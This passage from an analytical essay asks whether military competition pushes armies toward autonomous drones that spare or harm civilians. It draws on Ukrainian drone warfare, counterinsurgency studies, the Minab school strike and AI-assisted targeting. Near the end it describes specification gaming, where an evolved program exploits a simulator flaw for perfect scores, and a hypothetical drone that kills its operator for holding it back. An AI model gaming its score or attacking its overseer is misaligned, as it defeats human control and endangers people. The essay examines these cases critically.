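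Saving labour is another reason for armies to remove the operator, and it may prove a stronger one than jamming. A typical FPV strike takes three to six people, according to CSIS, and a fibre-optic drone still needs a pilot for every flight. Terminal guidance makes the pilot's job easier and usually takes less than a day to learn, but someone still has to find the target. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm that makes guidance modules, told CSIS it hopes pilots will eventually need only to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. An army short of soldiers would find such a drone attractive even if the enemy had no jammers.

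### The argument from speed

Removing the operator can also save time. The argument that competition will force armies to do this goes roughly as follows:

1. Some attacks arrive faster than a person can identify them and approve a response.
2. A defender who waits for approval will let some of them through.
3. Those attacks destroy ships, guns and crews, so the defender loses battles that it could have won.
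4. Armies will therefore stop requiring approval, or lose to armies that have.

Speed favours autonomy in missile defence. If a ship's radar detects a missile 21 kilometres away, flying towards it at 700 metres per second, the ship has 30 seconds to stop it. An officer might have time to approve a shot at one missile, but if ten arrive together, that leaves at most three seconds for each, minus the time the ship's weapons need. This is why guns such as Phalanx can fire without approval for each shot. The ethical risk is also fairly low because the intended target is a missile, although mistaking an airliner for one would be a disaster.

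The time available to defend against drones varies more. An FPV drone that appears 500 metres from a trench, flying at 100 kilometres per hour, arrives in 18 seconds. The Fourth Law plans sentry drones that would take off by themselves and ram such attackers. A Shahed, the long-range propeller drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, flies faster but can give defenders much more warning. If they detect one 20 kilometres away, flying at 180 kilometres per hour, they have almost seven minutes, which is plenty of time for someone to approve an interception.

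Shaheds are difficult to defend against because Russia uses so many of them, approximately 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, or about 170 a day. Ukraine relies increasingly on small interceptor drones, and UNITED24 Media reports success rates as high as 95% when they have AI assistance. Ukrainian rules still require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. If both the figure and the rule describe normal practice, requiring human approval does little to hinder these interceptions.

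The first premise is usually false for planned strikes. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that each mission has a 15–20-page, minute-by-minute plan. One target was more than 1,250 kilometres away, and the final approach is still mainly manual. Cutting ten seconds of human approval from a mission like this would achieve nothing. The argument from speed would be just as weak for a strike on a particular commander planned with the same care.

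Strikes near the front are faster, but armies can often save more time elsewhere than by removing the approval step. Russia's Glaz/Groza software, which connects drone operators directly to artillery and other firing units, has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. If a strike now takes six minutes, removing a ten-second approval would make it less than 3% faster.

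The hard case is a person who is visible only briefly. Someone running between two houses may be in view for five seconds, and an operator who needs ten will miss the shot. Missing one such shot rarely decides a battle, whereas letting one missile through can sink a ship. But an army that misses hundreds of them will notice, especially if it compares drones by hits. The operator would also have used those ten seconds to check whether the runner was a civilian or was trying to surrender, so the speed that makes these shots possible is also dangerous.

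Armies can also require human approval but leave operators too little time to judge each target properly. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each suggests a target every minute, the operator has three seconds per decision. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. His claim seems about right for the operator with 20 drones, but too strong for a pilot attacking one truck with a fibre-optic drone.

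Whether armies will move in that direction is disputed. CSIS argues that people will be unable to keep up with the amount of data and the pace of decisions in future wars between unmanned systems. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, thinks human control is still the more effective option at this stage of the war, according to Glavcom. Both could be right, since King is talking about the present and CSIS about the future. But the argument from speed doesn't yet show that armies that require human approval lose to those that don't, at least outside air and missile defence.

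### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded nearby and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In August, *The New York Times* reported that Ukrainian investigators believed the drone that killed them had selected its final target without a pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilians being killed by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

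The drone was a Molniya that apparently carried more capable software than the standard version. Investigators say operators programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where it was supposed to recognise and attack an object such as a propane tank. Before it could do so, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

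Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the Zaporizhzhia drone's module was not encrypted, so they could examine its stored images of the terrain and the code that they said listed the kinds of objects it could attack. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs were Jetson Orins.

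This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones by radio. Before the attack, Ukraine had also found a Molniya with a camera and computer but no antenna. The evidence that the drones could select targets is also fairly good, although it depends on Ukrainian officials' account of the code, and Ukraine has an interest in how people see Russian weapons. A drone without a radio link might have been flying to a fixed point, but the list of target types makes autonomous selection more likely.

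The fatal drone's actions are less certain. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, but the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii. The public evidence also doesn't establish whether that drone's software had already picked a tank when it hit the wall. A drone capable of choosing its own target probably killed the three people, but this isn't proven, and there is no evidence that it chose to attack them.

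Bad navigation seems to have been the immediate cause, and people had already chosen to attack a petrol station beside an apartment building. Better recognition of propane tanks would have fixed neither problem. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the wall and turned away, or might have crashed anyway, but there was no working link, so no pilot could try.

Zaporizhzhia's defenders have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If this works, Russia will have a reason to prefer drones that can recognise a propane tank behind the sheeting. Decoy military vehicles could have a more useful effect, because a drone trained to ignore them may also get better at ignoring tractors. But neither countermeasure gives Russia a reason to prefer drones that break off an attack when people are sheltering nearby.

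## Whether harming civilians makes a military less effective

An army could have a selfish reason to buy drones that spare civilians. If wrongful strikes made wars harder to win, a careless drone would simply be a worse weapon, and an army that cared only about winning would replace it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A strike on the wrong person or object wastes a munition, makes enemies of the survivors and costs the attacker allies.
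2. These losses are larger than anything the army gains by attacking on weaker evidence.
3. Armies notice the losses and work out which weapons cause them.
4. Armies drop weapons that make them less likely to win.
5. So armies will drop weapons that choose their targets badly.

If the argument is right, the war itself supplies the penalty in the elimination condition, and no court or regulator has to.

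The wasted munition adds little to the argument that harming civilians makes a military less effective. An army that ranks drones by hits per sortie already counts a strike on a tractor as a miss, and the careless design in the earlier example still ranked higher. The argument therefore depends on what happens after the strike, when the farmer's relatives decide which side to help.

### Frightened soldiers and careful machines

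The argument also depends on careful weapons existing. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen builds on Arkin's point that machines don't act out of fear. A soldier who sees a stranger with a gun may shoot because waiting could be fatal, even if the stranger carries the gun only for protection. A robot that waits risks only hardware, so commanders could demand stronger evidence before it fires and tolerate less harm to bystanders.

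Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does exactly what he intends. Real soldiers are often exhausted, angry or afraid, and Heller cites decades of psychological research on how badly people decide in such conditions. He thinks sensors and AI are improving so fast that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have. He also argues that the people who give the machine its targeting rules decide whom to kill, rather than the machine that carries them out.

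Heller is right about the comparison, but his point about rules is a problem for his optimism. If people write the targeting rules, their prejudices and mistakes can enter the weapon through those rules. A frightened soldier's misjudgement affects the people nearby, while an officer who labels every man of fighting age as a combatant puts that mistake into every drone that runs the software.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, recalls a long firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised the snipers and machine-gun team to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but he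 opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. He argues that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that a computer matching pixels to learned patterns can't judge which.

Human judgement failed in Khowst, which supports Heller's argument. But a machine that relied on the same reports might well have fired too. Its lack of fear would help avoid mistakes caused by fear, but not those caused by bad information.

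Fear is also a weaker reason to replace a drone pilot than to replace an infantryman. The pilot may be kilometres from the person on the screen, and losing the drone is usually acceptable. Riesen accepts that his argument about using less lethal force applies equally to remotely controlled vehicles. The rest of his case for autonomy is mainly that it spares operators guilt and psychological harm, which benefits them but doesn't make the weapon any better at choosing targets.

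A machine that can wait will do so only if someone sets it to, and an attack drone that circles for a better look uses up its battery and may lose the target. Arkin and Heller give reasons to think careful weapons are possible, but buyers will choose them only if they benefit from that care or value it for its own sake.

### Precision and discrimination

A weapon is precise if it hits what it is aimed at, and discriminating if it is aimed only at lawful targets. *Mistakes in War* (2024) recounts a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children in his family. The missile hit the car the crew had aimed at, but they had mistaken the aid worker for a militant, so a more accurate missile would still have killed him.

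Armies have strong reasons to want precision, since a miss wastes the munition and may reveal the attacker. Precision also spares bystanders when the target is the right one. But an army can become more precise while choosing worse targets.

Suppose one drone hits 95% of what it aims at, but only 80% of its intended targets are lawful. Another hits only 70%, but 98% of its intended targets are lawful. Over 100 attacks, the first, more precise drone hits 76 lawful targets and 19 unlawful ones, while the second, more discriminating drone hits about 69 lawful targets and one or two unlawful ones. An army that counts only hits will buy the precise drone and get more than ten times as many wrongful strikes. The spread of terminal guidance in Ukraine therefore shows that competition rewards precision, but it is poor evidence that competition rewards discrimination.

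### Bombing in Vietnam

The strongest evidence that harming civilians backfires comes from the Vietnam War, where weapons were very imprecise. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) covers more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets from July to December 1969. US advisers regularly filled in questionnaires about each hamlet, and the military used the answers to rate Viet Cong strength there on a five-point scale. The paper combines these ratings with records of where American aircraft dropped bombs, and counts a hamlet as bombed if an attack fell within two kilometres of its centre.

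Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74% of those bombed in September were still fully under their control in December, compared with 51% of those not bombed. Hamlets that started out contested or under government control also tended to move further towards the Viet Cong if they were bombed.

Fully insurgent hamlets got about ten times as many attacks as fully government ones, so the insurgents' existing strength, rather than the bombing, might explain the Viet Cong's later gains. Kocher and colleagues compared hamlets with the same earlier rating and accounted for control in the surrounding district, and bombing still predicted Viet Cong gains. But the pilots or planners might still have known something about a hamlet that the ratings missed.

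Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*, found a way around this problem. An algorithm turned the answers to 169 questions into a security score between 1 and 5 for each hamlet, but the computer printed only the nearest whole number. A hamlet that scored 3.49 was printed as a 3 and one that scored 3.51 as a 4, although the two were practically identical. Planners used the printed scores when allocating air strikes, and hamlets just below a cutoff were significantly more likely to be hit. Comparing hamlets just above and just below the cutoffs is therefore close to an experiment.

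Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points (38% of the sample had one). It also raised the chance of a Viet Cong attack by 9 points and cut the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. The cutoffs had no such effects in a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody passed them on, so the bombing itself very likely strengthened the insurgency.

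Dell and Querubin also compared villages near the boundary between two military regions. The US Marines placed soldiers in villages and funded development projects in one region, while the Army relied on heavy firepower in the other. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marines' side, and people there had more favourable views of the United States. The two services may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is less convincing than the one based on rounding.

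These results support the optimistic argument, but they concern bombing on an enormous scale. A drone that selects targets poorly may make wrongful strikes too rarely to turn the people of a province against the army that uses it.

### Civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan

Evidence from Iraq comes closer to measuring the effect of a single wrongful strike. In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro (2012) followed all 104 Iraqi districts week by week from 2004 to early 2009. Insurgents attacked more in the week after the US-led Coalition killed civilians, and less in the week after they themselves killed civilians during their own attacks.

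Condra and Shapiro estimated the size of the effect by comparing district-weeks with similar recent histories of violence. Each civilian the Coalition killed predicted 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people in the next week. The median incident killed two civilians, which would lead to about one extra attack in a district of 300,000 people.

The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. In the same study, a regression on week-to-week changes gives an estimate of 0.0027 attacks per 100,000 people, about one-sixtieth as large. The increase after Coalition killings also appears only in the more urban half of districts.

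A drop in tips from residents seems to explain much of the effect. An army fighting insurgents needs residents to tell it who planted a bomb or where fighters are sleeping. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) used declassified records and found that Iraqis gave Coalition forces fewer tips after those forces killed civilians. This fits Condra and Shapiro's findings. Shootings and roadside bombs, which neighbours can often report in advance, became more frequent after Coalition forces killed civilians, while attacks with rockets and other weapons fired from a distance did not.

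Shapiro also estimated that in Afghanistan's Helmand Province, avoiding ten average-sized incidents of civilian casualties would mean six fewer attacks on US personnel and one fewer American casualty, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. At that rate, the 50 wrongful strikes that the careless drone in the earlier example makes per 1,000 sorties would lead to about 30 more attacks on the army and five more army casualties, in exchange for 60 more hits on the enemy.

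Many commanders would accept that trade. A government fighting a distant war with little support at home might not, especially if the strikes also drove away allies, an effect this calculation leaves out. The comparison mixes invented numbers with estimates from one province, so it can't settle whether careful targeting gives a military advantage. But it shows that a careless weapon can be more effective overall than a careful one, even when its wrongful strikes do real harm to the military using it.

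### Shelling in Chechnya

In Chechnya, harming civilians seems to have reduced rebel attacks. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people. It compared 73 places that were shelled with 74 that were not, matching them on features such as population, terrain and earlier violence. In the 90 days after a strike, rebel attacks fell by 24% in the shelled places relative to the others.

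Much of the shelling was close to random. About 71% came from a base that fired at irregular times as a matter of doctrine, to make movement dangerous for the rebels. Most of the rest came from another base, and Lyall attributes it mainly to drunk soldiers and accidents. Russian gunners were therefore unlikely to have been picking villages where the rebellion was already fading.

Lyall suggests that shelling can turn villagers against rebels by showing that the rebels can't protect the village and that their presence endangers it. Villagers may then press the rebels to stop attacking from nearby, or may even side with the government. Rebels who depend on the village for food and shelter would have to take that pressure seriously.

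Kocher and colleagues offer two explanations for why this result differs from theirs. Chechen rebels fought in small local groups, which villagers could influence, while the Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from outside the village. The studies also measured different outcomes, rebel attacks in Chechnya and control of villages in Vietnam. Attacks can fall because the rebels have lost a village, or because they control it so completely that they have nobody left to attack there. Control is the better measure of who is winning, so the Vietnam results deserve more weight. Firmer rebel control of the shelled villages is an unlikely explanation for the Chechen result, though, because the rebels were losing ground in that war.

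### Why the effect changes direction

The amount of violence may matter as much as the kind. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that government violence strengthens a rebellion up to a threshold and then crushes it. Killing some of a rebel group's neighbours brings it recruits, but above that threshold the group loses people faster than it can replace them. Supporting the rebels also becomes more dangerous than supporting the government, even if the government kills more innocent people than the rebels do.

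Zhukov studied how government violence affected rebel attacks, using monthly records from Chechnya's 14 districts from 2000 to 2012. His model predicts less than one rebel attack after a month without government violence, 18 after a month with 100 government operations, and less than one after a month with 250. Data from 71 other countries usually show the same rise and fall. The government operations include arrests and assassinations as well as shelling, so the results don't isolate the effect of harming civilians.

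The average Chechen district saw 17 operations a month, far below the peak of the curve. An army that occasionally hits the wrong people is probably also below the peak, where wrongful strikes make things worse for it. Getting past the peak takes violence on a scale that many governments can't or won't use. But cheap drones could make that scale affordable for an army willing to go that far.

Zhukov also finds that governments with more secret police agencies reach the peak at lower levels of violence, and suggests that better information lets them punish their opponents more selectively. This does not necessarily favour weapons that spare civilians, because researchers who study civil wars use "selective" in a special sense. As Kocher and colleagues explain, selective violence targets people whom the attacker individually suspects of helping the enemy, and many of those people are civilians.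 A drone that could find and kill only suspected informers might be very effective against a rebellion, but every such killing would break the legal rule of distinction, however well the drone told opponents from supporters.

The effect of harming civilians also depends on whom people blame. In Iraq, the backlash against insurgents who killed civilians was not detectable in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular. If two armies fly similar drones over the same town, residents may not know whose drone hit a bus and may blame whichever side they already hate, so the army responsible may escape some of the backlash.

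The effect found in Iraq mostly disappears when two regular armies fight along a front. An army fighting insurgents needs help from the people it is bombing. A farmer behind enemy lines was probably not sending the attacker tips, so the attacker loses no information by killing him. Russia is unlikely to have lost any informants through the three deaths at Zaporizhzhia. Such deaths may still make the other side more determined to fight or persuade foreign governments to send it more weapons, but these effects are spread over a whole war and are hard to attribute to a particular drone.

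Delayed effects make the problem worse. The Iraqi study measured attacks a week later, while the studies of Chechen shelling and Vietnamese bombing covered about three months. An army could in principle learn from effects that quick, but it could also be misled by them if shelling quietens a village for a season and leaves resentments that last for decades. Zhukov notes that violence returned to Chechnya in the 1990s after two centuries of Russian and Soviet efforts to suppress it, including mass deportation. An army that reorders drones every few months will judge them by their short-term effects.

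### Attackers who want to harm civilians

Many armies have hit civilians on purpose, contrary to the assumption so far that an army would rather not. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main reasons. States in long wars of attrition target civilians because they are desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives. States that want to annex land target civilians to get rid of people who might resist them.

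Democracy does not reliably protect civilians in war. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes finds that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians in desperate circumstances. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) finds that in wars of attrition, democracies kill about as many civilians as autocracies do, and perhaps more. Drones that need no pilot are also most attractive in long wars that use up soldiers, so the demand for autonomy and the temptation to target civilians may rise together.

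These findings don't show that targeting civilians works, and there is good reason to doubt that it does, at least for rebels. *Do Terrorists Win?* (2016) compares civil wars and concludes that terrorism is not a particularly effective way to win outright or gain concessions. But which weapons are selected depends on what buyers believe is effective. An army that wrongly thinks terror will make the enemy surrender will keep buying weapons that cause terror until defeat or a new government changes its mind.

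Such an army counts wrongful strikes in a drone's favor. If it values each one as much as half a hit, the careless drone's advantage in the earlier example grows from 0.06 hits per sortie to 0.085. Telling the army about more of these strikes then makes the problem worse, because the army gives the drone credit for them.

Better technology doesn't help in this case either, because software that can reliably tell civilians from soldiers can also be set to attack civilians. *Military capacity and state perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* examines conflicts between 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011. It finds that more capable militaries committed more violence against civilians where this did the government little political damage, such as in autocracies or when the victims belonged to ethnic groups outside the government's base.

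Intentions are often less clear than this. American rules in Vietnam restricted air strikes near populated places, and Kocher and colleagues cite no direct evidence of a general policy of terrorising South Vietnamese civilians. Yet General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces there, remarked that the air war "does deprive the enemy of population, doesn't it?" Weapons that hit civilians can stay in use because a commander who thinks this way sees no reason to replace them, even if he never orders attacks on civilians.

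### Whether armies act on the cost

Armies that want to avoid civilian deaths sometimes notice that those deaths hurt their own war effort. In January 2009, more than seven years into the war in Afghanistan, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, told Congress that civilian casualties were doing "enormous harm" there, a statement that Condra and Shapiro quote as typical of American policymakers. General Stanley McChrystal then made reducing those casualties a major part of his strategy as commander in Afghanistan.

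McChrystal's strategy also changed how troops fought rather than eliminating a weapon. An army that learns a drone makes too many mistakes in towns can forbid its use there and keep ordering it for open country. This may save many lives, but the design stays in production, and a later commander under more pressure can lift the restriction.

Air Force planners in Vietnam used unusually detailed data on conditions in each hamlet. When bombing made a hamlet less secure, its score for the next quarter tended to fall. Dell and Querubin found that the lower score made the hamlet more likely to be bombed again.

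## Whether wrongful strikes are detected and lead to redesign

For wrongful strikes to lead to better drones, someone has to learn that a strike was wrong, work out why, and then change the weapon or stop buying it. An army can have good data on the harm it does and still continue, as the bombing planners in Vietnam did.

### From one strike to a new design

Suppose a drone with no video link kills a farmer on a tractor ten kilometres behind the enemy's front. The crew that launched it knows only that it flew off and didn't come back. The army may learn of the death from a reconnaissance flight, a news report or the enemy, or it may never find out. If the army does find out, an officer has to decide whether to open an inquiry.

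The inquiry then has to find the cause. The intelligence may have been wrong (someone reported army trucks on that road), the operator may have set too wide a search area, or the software may have mistaken the tractor for a truck. Even if investigators blame the software, the army can decide not to fix it.

The detection rate, d, is the product of the rates at each of these steps. If the army notices half of a design's wrongful strikes, properly investigates 40% of those it notices, and traces 30% of those it investigates to the design, d is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. In the earlier example of two competing drones, d × c had to exceed 1.2 before the careless one was at a disadvantage, so the penalty for each traced strike, c, would have to be equivalent to losing more than 20 hits.

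| Noticed | Investigated | Traced to the design | Detection rate (d) | Penalty needed per traced strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 0.06 | more than 20 hits |
| 100% | 40% | 30% | 0.12 | more than 10 hits |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.73 | more than 1.6 hits |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 | no penalty is enough |

Perfect battlefield surveillance would only double the detection rate in the top row. In the bottom row, investigators always blame the intelligence or the operator.

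Redesign requires detecting far fewer wrongful strikes than punishment does. The careless drone makes 50 wrongful strikes per 1,000 sorties. If the army has a 6% chance of tracing each one, it has about a 95% chance of tracing at least one of them. A maker that wants to fix the fault may need only that one case, since a fix applies to every later drone, though a single case is easy to dismiss as a freak accident. If a fault causes only one wrongful strike per 1,000 sorties, the army's chance of tracing a case over those sorties falls to 6%.

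These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones for autonomous weapons. The real ones may well be low, because a one-way drone destroys itself along with its target and, if it has no radio link, sends back no pictures. Ukrainian investigators did recover code from the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, but they work for the side that was attacked, and Russia decides whether to change the drone.

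### Deaths missing from the records

The evidence is better for air strikes by crewed aircraft and piloted drones. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, where a US-led coalition was fighting the Islamic State. About one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians. The coalition's figures for Iraq implied one in 157, so the rate they found was about 31 times the official one.

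The 31-fold gap is far too large to be explained by either the choice of sites or the lawfulness of some strikes. The sites were in areas of heavy fighting, so the rate for the whole country may have been lower, and some of the strikes may have been lawful, since proportionality permits some civilian deaths. In the Syrian city of Raqqa, Amnesty International and Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, counted more than 1,600 civilians killed in the coalition's 2017 campaign. By 2019 the coalition had admitted killing 159.

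One reason for such gaps is that military investigators seldom visit the site of a strike. *In Search of Answers* (2020), by Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, reviewed 228 US military investigations of civilian harm from 2002 to 2015 and found that investigators had visited the site in only 16% of them. Investigators who don't visit have to rely largely on the military's own footage and logs, which may contain the same mistake that led to the strike. For example, a crew that mistook a family for fighters will have logged the dead as fighters.

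The records can also be wrong about the cause. Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's assessments of reported civilian deaths. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) found that the military attributed only 4% of its confirmed cases to misidentification. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. An air force that believed its own figures would see little reason to spend money on identifying people more accurately.

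### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of a US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Tomahawks don't select their own targets, and people had approved this one before launch, but software had helped the US military prepare its target list. The school's size and the number of children killed made the strike impossible to overlook, so it is a good test of what happens after a wrongful strike is detected.

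Counts of the dead differ, though by less than they did at first. Iranian officials were still saying more than 175 in May, according to Reuters' *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion*. The local prosecutor had already announced in April that a detailed investigation had reduced an earlier count of 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Dhaka Tribune's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* gives the same breakdown without the fetus. Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives Airwars' full range as 157 to 168. The Airwars count deserves the most weight because researchers checked its names against many sources.

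Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Within days, US investigators thought American forces were probably to blame, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which had carried out the strike. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

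The Pentagon has not shared its report on the Iran school strike. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, but in October Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

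In the latest published finding by an official body, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The mission also concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The failure was therefore in distinguishing civilian from military targets rather than in precision. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

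### What software had to do with it

Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described its findings to the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and the main military intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. Satellite images showed new walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings by 2018. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

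That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

Before the war, Centcom loaded the site into Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. Maven, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and coordinate strikes. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but they couldn't explain why they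 expected this.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years. They thought AI would probably have avoided the error, since an internet search could have turned up the school.

The two accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake and failed to correct it. The software then carried it forward so fast that there was little time to catch it, and some users thought the software was doing the checking. No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude picked out the school independently, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also notes. It isn't publicly known how the software ranked the school against other targets, or whether Centcom carried out target vetting, an optional check of the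 intelligence behind a target.

The strike had so many causes that each party can blame another. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The military can blame old intelligence, and the analyst did write the note. Even after a long and competent investigation, a strike like this might never count against any particular product in the way elimination requires.

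After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Centcom also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

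In the Price equation, these fixes belong to the transmission term, since Maven changed without losing market share to a competitor. They show that redesign can follow a wrongful strike even when the maker denies fault and the government won't admit it carried out the strike. How much the new checks help is unknown, and they could encourage staff to rely on Maven even more.

### The people who look for mistakes

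After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the United States built up a staff to prevent and study civilian harm. Congress directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022, and regional commands had teams of their own. Hegseth cut about 90% of the posts across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, according to the Los Angeles Times.

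No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine in recent years and included mapping where civilians were. The officials blamed a lack of staff and a decision to leave the team out of planning. They weren't sure that a review would have caught the error.

The cuts also stopped the Center's work on updating no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Center, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there. The problem therefore predated the cuts, which removed people who were fixing it.

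Public reporting has become slower too. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. Nearly three months after Minab, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, appeared before a House committee and refused to accept responsibility. He also said Centcom had reviewed 39 reported strikes on schools and found that only the one in Minab matched an American strike, according to Anadolu's *US lawmakers press CENTCOM chief on deadly Iran school strike*. That may be correct, but outsiders can't check it without the underlying records.

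Smaller strikes attract much less scrutiny. On September 1, US strikes near a communications tower in the Iranian town of Kuhestak killed five civilians during a wedding. Vice President JD Vance promised an investigation, but Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* found no sign that one was under way. A drone that kills people one or two at a time would probably attract even less scrutiny.

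There are some signs, however, that the detection and correction of wrongful strikes may improve. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force the report's release. In April the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine with new material on reducing civilian harm. The same doctrine says the US military may have to adopt completely autonomous systems, according to Bloomberg News. It also suggests that AI could check information by comparing data from several sources. Software may be good at this kind of checking, but someone still has to find out which targets it got wrong.

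### What a model learns from its own strikes

Developers usually improve recognition software by training, which means showing a model many labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers so that its answers match the labels more often. Another method, evolutionary search, makes many slightly altered copies of a design, scores each one, keeps the best and repeats the process. Both methods favour whatever scores well, as an army's orders do, and do nothing to reduce harm that the score leaves out.

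*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from aviation. The engineer Robert Feldt was evolving programs to brake a simulated aircraft as it landed, and the score penalised violent braking. But the simulator couldn't store very large forces and recorded them as zero. The search found programs that got perfect scores by braking hard enough to wreck a real aircraft.

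A more famous story, about a simulated drone, is hypothetical. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference that the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator for holding it back. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment.

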